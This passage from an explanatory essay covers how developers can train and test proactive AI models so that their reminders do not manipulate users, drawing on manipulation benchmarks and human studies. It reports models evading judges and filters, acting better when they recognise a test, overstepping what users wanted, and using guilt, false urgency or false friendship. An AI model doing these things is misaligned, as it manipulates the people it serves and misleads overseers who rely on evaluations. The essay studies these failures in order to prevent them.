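Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round and earns 1, because its objective is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does.

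If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the second agent does take the short path. The researchers say this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to events without trying to cause them. But it leaves a serious gap in the case of the curry prompt, because the runner was tired from her meetings, not from anything her assistant did. A path-specific objective would remove the assistant's incentive to wear her out, but the assistant could still benefit from waiting until she was worn out.

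Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever it showed them. The readers' tastes still changed, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The researchers conclude that their method is safe only where accidental influence does little harm. Guilt may not meet that condition, since a factual message about two missed runs could hurt someone even if the assistant gained nothing from her guilt.

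The 28% figure would also be hard to obtain, because a company can't send someone a guilt-laden message while preventing her from feeling guilty. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify path-specific effects without further assumptions, unless the effects occur within a single step. They therefore suggest estimating these effects in simulation, which again requires a good model of the person.

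### Written rules as marking criteria

A reviewer can check a message against written rules without estimating anyone's feelings. The reviewer can be another language model, as in the *ProPerSim* experiments. For the runner's assistant, the rules might require it to give its true reason for each prompt, mention any commission, respect her earlier refusals and never claim to miss her. A developer could deduct points for each rule broken, so that a message like "Don't let yourself down again" is penalized before it reaches any user.

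The reviewer should have the timing rule, the commission and her past refusals in front of it as well as the message.

The judge that scores an assistant's prompts should not know whether they worked. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) take this precaution in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, which evaluates the questions that assistants ask during a task. Their judge rates how useful an answer is likely to be before seeing the reply or the outcome. A question loses marks if the user has already given the answer or if the assistant could look it up. Applied to reminders, this would stop a judge from excusing a manipulative message because the user then went for a run.

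More worryingly, model judges may trust an assistant that does its work well even when it goes further than the user wanted, for instance by making a change when it should only have suggested one. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software in simulations lasting seven to ten days, and measured the quality of the work separately from overstepping. The judges' ratings of trust mostly followed the quality of the work and responded little to overstepping.

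People reacted differently. In a study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after one such overstep, even when the work was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the assistant went back to behaving as they wished. Oh and colleagues didn't study manipulative wording. Still, a judge that accepts overstepping because the result is good might also accept a guilt trip that gets someone to exercise. A developer would do better to ask the judge narrow questions, such as whether the message mentions the commission, and to compare its answers regularly with those of real users.

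Training can also teach a model to get around its judge, just as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to evade a filter. Developers therefore need to update the written criteria as new tactics appear.

### Charging for recent messages

A reviewer who checks messages one at a time can approve twenty that are unbearable together. The endorsement score doesn't capture this cumulative burden either, because it is calculated as if people who declined a reminder were unaffected by receiving it.

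Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, built a cost for repeated messages into the second version of HeartSteps. The app keeps a running measure of recent messages, called the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a message since the last decision

With five decisions a day, the effect of one message on the dosage halves in about 2.7 days. The app estimates how much the next suggestion would increase walking in the following half hour, and how much a higher dosage would reduce walking later. It is more likely to send the suggestion if the gain exceeds the loss.

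Suppose a suggestion would add 150 steps now. If the runner has had few messages lately, it might reduce her later steps by 40, so it is still worth sending. After a week of constant suggestions, the reduction might be 180, and it would be better not to send it. These figures are invented, and the real app uses the logarithm of the step count, but it makes the same comparison. In simulations based on 37 people from the first trial, the method did better for 29 of them than an algorithm that used only the immediate effect.

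In a pilot with eight people, one person walked much more at first, but the suggestions began to lose their effect around 10 July, and the app didn't begin to cut back properly until 16 July. Another person's walking never improved, yet the app still had a 20% to 40% chance of sending a suggestion at each opportunity. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm to deal with both problems.

A more basic problem is that the app measures the burden of its messages only in lost steps. Like Duolingo's penalty for repetition, this measure doesn't count annoyance if the message keeps working. The developer would have to ask people how much they mind the messages and subtract a separate penalty based on their answers. The survey should include people who declined.

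### Limits that a reward can't outweigh

An assistant that is only penalized for sending a message will still send it when the expected gain is large enough, but a hard limit prevents this. HeartSteps already has such a limit and sends nothing if the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving.

The simplest limits are on frequency. Zhang and colleagues compared them with instructions in a simulated customer service test of eight models. The assistants asked questions rather than sending reminders, but the risk of interrupting too often was the same. The test scored demands on attention by counting every question and giving more weight to those that were hard to read or unnecessary.

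| Policy | Success at the task | Cost to the user's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ask freely | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Instructed to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Limited to between one and three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |

Both columns are on a scale of 0 to 100. Telling the models to be considerate helped a little. Setting a limit more than halved the cost and kept about nine-tenths of the success. Having the model check each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by a further 13%. A similar check could compare each new prompt with the user's past refusals.

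Even if an assistant may send only three prompts a day, rewarding it when people accept them will train it to send the three they find hardest to refuse. The curry prompt on an exhausting evening could easily be one of them. The developer therefore also needs to limit when the assistant can sell something.

Removing estimates of the runner's tiredness from the data won't achieve that on its own, because the model can still count her meetings or learn that she answers in fewer words after a long day. It is safer not to let the model choose when to send any prompt that could earn the provider money. The runner could choose a time for dinner suggestions herself, such as five o'clock, when she still has the energy to cook.

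When a user shows signs of exhaustion, the assistant could still send nothing or make a request easier, as in Marsfeldt and colleagues' message to stroke patients. But software outside the model would have to stop it from using those signs to time a sale, because training on users' taps would reward the model for getting around a rule against this.

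## Testing whether an assistant's prompts manipulate

After training an assistant and setting limits on it, a developer still has to find out what kinds of messages it sends. Researchers have built several tests for manipulation by language models, but nearly all grade replies to a user's message and so don't cover habit-aware prompts.

### Tests that grade replies

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models for "dark patterns", designs that lead people to act against their own intentions, often for a company's profit. The researchers wrote messages meant to provoke six of these patterns and had language models write more, for a total of 660. Each model answered every message once, and three models marked the answers.

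One of the six patterns is user retention, which here means trying to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The models did this in 77% of conversations on average, with rates from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, because the messages were designed to provoke it and all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

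"I've missed you" fits this definition of user retention, but "Your 40-day streak ends tonight" doesn't, because it doesn't present the assistant as a friend. Another category, brand bias, covers chatbots that favour their own company's products, so it wouldn't cover one that recommends a restaurant's curry to earn a commission. Kran and colleagues also point out that models in apps with push notifications might nag people, which their test doesn't measure.

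*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models support people's ability to shape their own future. It tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated messages for each behaviour. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. The benchmark then averages the scores and converts them to percentages.

Of the behaviours tested, Avoid Value Manipulation is the closest to the dispute over the bedtime prompt. In these messages, a user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and a conventional benefit, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but scored lowest here, at 25.1%. An assistant that urges the runner to sleep when she would rather perfect her slides makes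 a similar mistake, although mentioning the time once could be reasonable advice.

Another behaviour, Maintain Social Boundaries, shows how quickly a marking scheme can become outdated. A model loses points for claiming an ability it lacks, such as checking in with the user proactively. That rule was sensible for a chatbot that could only reply, but a dot can check in, so the scheme would need a new question about whether the user wants check-ins.

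OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the measure in 2025, with language models as graders. In the version in the GPT-6 Astra system card, simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations that change in response to the model's answers. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while two smaller GPT-6 models did not differ significantly from theirs.

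Long conversations can reveal that a user is gradually becoming dependent on the assistant, which a single reply would not. But averaging over messages can hide a rare, serious failure. An assistant that sends 50 messages and once begs the user to stay would still score 98%. The system card's appendix on dots reports no result for emotional reliance, although texts sent between conversations could also encourage attachment.

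A newer test, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), covers more tactics. Each of 13 models held 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. A judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

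The simulated user always spoke first in these conversations, and the assistant received a hidden instruction setting its main objective. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the results, so the scores depend partly on what it labels manipulative and on how easily its simulated user gives in.

### Tests on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one fund, while others read cards that favoured one. Afterwards everyone could change their allocation and stake a small real bonus on it.

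The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their minds or acted. They gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. They told the first to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave the second no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone.

In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. In finance and health, however, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures. A developer therefore can't estimate how much an assistant influences people by counting these tactics, or conclude that it doesn't manipulate because the tactics failed.

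Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. This could mean that appeals to guilt make people harder to persuade, or that the model used guilt when someone was already resisting. In Yue and colleagues' study, by contrast, the simulated user resisted least where emotional blackmail was most common. A developer who tested only on simulated users might therefore misjudge which messages put pressure on real people.

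These studies also differ considerably from the runner's situation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presents them as research into how AI could be misused, and both versions of the model had secret instructions to persuade. An assistant can learn to suggest curry on exhausting evenings without such instructions. Participants had one conversation with a model that knew nothing about their habits, and the researchers leave highly personalized influence on vulnerable people to future work.

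### Tests that last several days

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) warns that proactive assistants' effects on people may appear only over time, and that judging the final output isn't enough. The multi-day simulations by Oh and colleagues come closest to addressing this concern. In their ten scenarios, an assistant can use earlier exchanges to infer what a user needs, offer help unasked, or do nothing. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the assistant to go without asking.

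The quality of an assistant's work correlated only weakly with its timing (0.31) and its fit with the user's wishes (0.34). An assistant can therefore be good at finding useful things to do but poor at judging when to do them or when to ask. But the simulations don't measure whether the assistant's wording pressures anyone.

Other recent work on proactive assistants has the same gap. *PASK* (2026) sets an assistant the goal of maximizing the help it gives minus the burden of interrupting. This is much like the interruption rule, which favoured the curry prompt when its estimates came from acceptance rates. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) reports an assistant's success and the burden on its user separately. In its tests, the assistant deals with a platform that works against the user, but the runner may also need protection from the company that provides the assistant.

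### Testing the assistant's choices offline

A developer could fill these gaps with a protocol assembled from the research, though no company has reported running all of it. In the first stage, the developer works offline, sending nothing to users, and changes one feature of a prompt at a time.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "You usually run on Tuesdays. It's dry until six." | "Time for your run." |
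| Timing | The curry prompt at five o'clock | The curry prompt at nine, after six meetings |
| Emotional wording | "It's dry until six." | "Don't let yourself down again." |
| Whose interest it serves | The curry prompt with no commission | The same prompt with a commission |

For the first three features, the developer gives the assistant invented records of how often people respond to each version, and lets it send either version or nothing. The developer then swaps the response figures and runs the scenario again. If the assistant chooses "Don't let yourself down again" only when the records show a higher response rate for it, the assistant is choosing by expected response. This test applies Klenk's question about what a sender would do if another message worked better.

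The assistant doesn't choose whether there is a commission, so the fourth feature needs a different comparison. The developer runs the same scenario with and without a commission and counts how often the assistant sends the prompt in each case. The commission should make no difference, since the user gains nothing from it.

The developer should also vary what the user wants. The figures in this invented example are the share of runs in which the assistant sends the curry prompt.

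| What she said that morning | Records show that she accepts 20% of the time | Records show that she accepts 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She would like a dinner suggestion | 85% | 90% |
| She means to cook | 10% | 60% |

When she means to cook, a higher expected response makes the assistant 50 percentage points more likely to send the prompt, but it has little effect when she wants a suggestion. An assistant that followed her goal would rarely send the prompt when she means to cook, regardless of the expected response.

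A high acceptance rate can be evidence of what a user wants, so an assistant isn't necessarily wrong to consider it. A test scenario has to rule out that innocent explanation. For instance, it could show that the user usually accepts on evenings when she had planned to cook, and often says the next day that she wishes she hadn't accepted.

The test should have the assistant write its own messages as well as choose between given ones, because Sturgeon and colleagues found early on that models' multiple-choice answers didn't match their free-form answers. The developer should also test the whole product, including any separate scheduler.

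Some scenarios should last several simulated weeks, during which the user refuses a prompt more than once. The developer can then see whether the assistant stops prompting, waits, or repeats the prompt in more emotional language.

### When the graders disagree

Someone has to grade the messages that the assistant writes freely. Language models can grade thousands of them, but their grades don't always match one another or the grades people give.

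Sturgeon and colleagues compared the verdicts of model graders and 468 paid online workers, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between pairs of model graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. The main grader, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.58 against the workers' average verdict, while individual workers scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3.

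High agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. They may also favour models from their own family. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini judged its own family's brand bias more leniently than the GPT and Claude graders did. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its own model to decide whether its assistant promotes the company's interests.

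A grader that works well on one subject may fail on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* checked its grader against 5,401 human annotations of conversations, mostly by online workers. The researchers had validated it only on public policy, so they didn't use it to count tactics in finance or health. A developer would need a similar check on short reminders, where the grader may have only a single word, such as "usually", to judge.

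Even a good grader can badly overstate a rare problem. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's prompts are manipulative, and that the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7% of all prompts, more than three times the true figure. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged prompts are innocent. If the developer has measured both error rates on messages that people have checked, the true rate can be recovered:

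(0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

Some disagreements will remain because people have different ideas of manipulation. One grader might object to the streak prompt because it applies pressure, while another might pass it because it hides nothing about the streak. A majority vote would conceal that disagreement. The developer could instead report separate scores for hidden purpose, false emphasis, pressure and indifference to reasons, and show the disputed messages to people like those who would receive them.

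### Models that recognize a test

An assistant may also behave better because it detects a test. OpenAI looked for signs of this by replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding tool, Codex. Each replay kept the start of the real conversation and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn. The written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models.

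Astra recognised artificial scenarios as tests more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found comments about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

A partial check is to exclude cases where a model mentions a test and see whether the result holds. OpenAI did this with its replays, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model might recognize a test without writing that down, and Astra is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. It followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

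A scenario that places the company's commission right beside the user's resolution to cook is likely to look like a test to the assistant. It would be more natural to put the resolution in a message from that morning and the commission in the restaurant's data. A developer could also replay real occasions, with the users' permission, and let the assistant decide again what to send. The developer should compare the results with a random sample of messages the product sent to users. If graders find appeals to guilt in 1% of the test messages and 4% of the real ones, the developer should trust the 4% figure.

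### Testing with users

The offline stage shows what the assistant chooses to send but not how the message affects users. To measure that effect, the developer can randomly assign each user to one of three groups from the earlier experiment with the run and curry prompts: no prompt, the prompt, or the prompt with its full reasons.

Suppose the developer tests a dinner suggestion for six weeks, sending it to users whether or not they had planned to cook. The results might look like these invented figures.

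| | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on a given evening | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Are glad, a week later, that they got the prompt | – | 45% | 70% |
| Have turned such prompts off by week six | – | 12% | 9% |
| Order on a given evening after the prompts stop | 20% | 28% | 21% |

The prompt doubles orders, but half of the extra orders disappear when users are told why they received it. Fewer than half of the users who got the unexplained version are glad they did.

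To fill in the last row, the developer has to stop the prompts and keep tracking users for a few weeks. In this example, users who had received unexplained prompts still order more than the others, so the prompts may have left them with a habit. For the run prompt, the same pattern could be a good result, since the runner wanted to run more. The developer should also count how many people ask for the prompts back, because asking is better evidence that they valued the prompts than tapping on one the night it appeared.

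Opt-outs can distort these comparisons. If annoyed users opt out and the developer counts only those who remain, an unpopular prompt will seem to improve over time. The developer should therefore analyze all users in the groups they started in, including those who turned the prompts off in the first week.

To plan the trial, the developer has to decide what difference it must be able to detect. Suppose that this is a fall in the response from 40% to 30% when users see the reasons. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, each group needs

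n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

users. The 0.35 is the average of the two response rates and 0.65 is the rest. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Three groups need about 1,070 users, or more if some are likely to drop out. This counts one evening per user. Recording more evenings helps, but less than recruiting more people would, because one person's evenings resemble each other.

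The developer should choose the main outcome before the trial begins. With four outcomes and several prompts, some difference will probably pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

### Reporting vulnerable users separately

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 95% of users endorse a prompt 80% of the time and the other 5% endorse it 30% of the time, the overall rate is still 77.5%. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) warns that a certain tone or urgency may influence some groups more easily than others, and recommends checking that a system hasn't learned to exploit those groups for more clicks.

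A trial that is large enough for users in general may be far too small for a subgroup, such as users in debt. If one user in ten is in debt, a group of 356 includes only about 36 of them, enough to reliably detect a fall in their response rate from 40% to about 11% or lower. To detect a fall from 40% to 30%, the developer would need 356 users in debt per group, or about 3,560 users per group if recruiting at random.

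Finding these users creates a privacy problem, because an assistant that infers who is lonely or in debt could use that knowledge to time its prompts. It would be safer to ask people about their circumstances when they join the trial and have an outside researcher keep the answers away from the product. Results also vary by country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States, so a trial in California may not predict how users in Delhi would respond.

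Asking people whether they are glad they received a prompt also has limits. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which 34 participants came to treat dark patterns as normal and called them "helpful". This is another reason for the survey to state the relevant facts before asking for a verdict.

### Consent to a trial of hidden reasons

To measure how much a prompt's effect depends on hiding the reasons behind it, the developer has to hide those reasons from some users. A consent form that explained everything would reveal the reasons to the second group, making it the same as the third.

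The Google DeepMind researchers dealt with this by deceiving volunteers about things that couldn't hurt them and then telling them the truth. The funds, food supplements and charities in the studies were fictitious. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining what had happened and had to take a quiz to check that they understood it.

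A trial in someone's own assistant is harder to make harmless, because the dinners and the money are real. The developer could ask for consent in general terms, telling users that for six weeks some reminders will differ in wording, timing and explanation, others won't arrive, and the company will explain each one at the end. People who agree may be more trusting than most users. They may also be more suspicious of prompts than usual during the trial, which could make the unexplained version look less effective than it would be in normal use.

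The company should refund any commission it earns during the trial, let people leave without losing their other reminders, and stop early if regret passes a limit set in advance. It should exclude the tablets prompt, because the runner asked for that reminder and missing a dose could harm her.

Some prompts don't need a live trial. If an assistant writes "I've missed you" in the offline stage, the company already knows the statement is false, and measuring how well it works would mean sending it to people. Live trials are better kept for prompts that users might reasonably want, such as the run and bedtime prompts, because only users can say whether the help was welcome.
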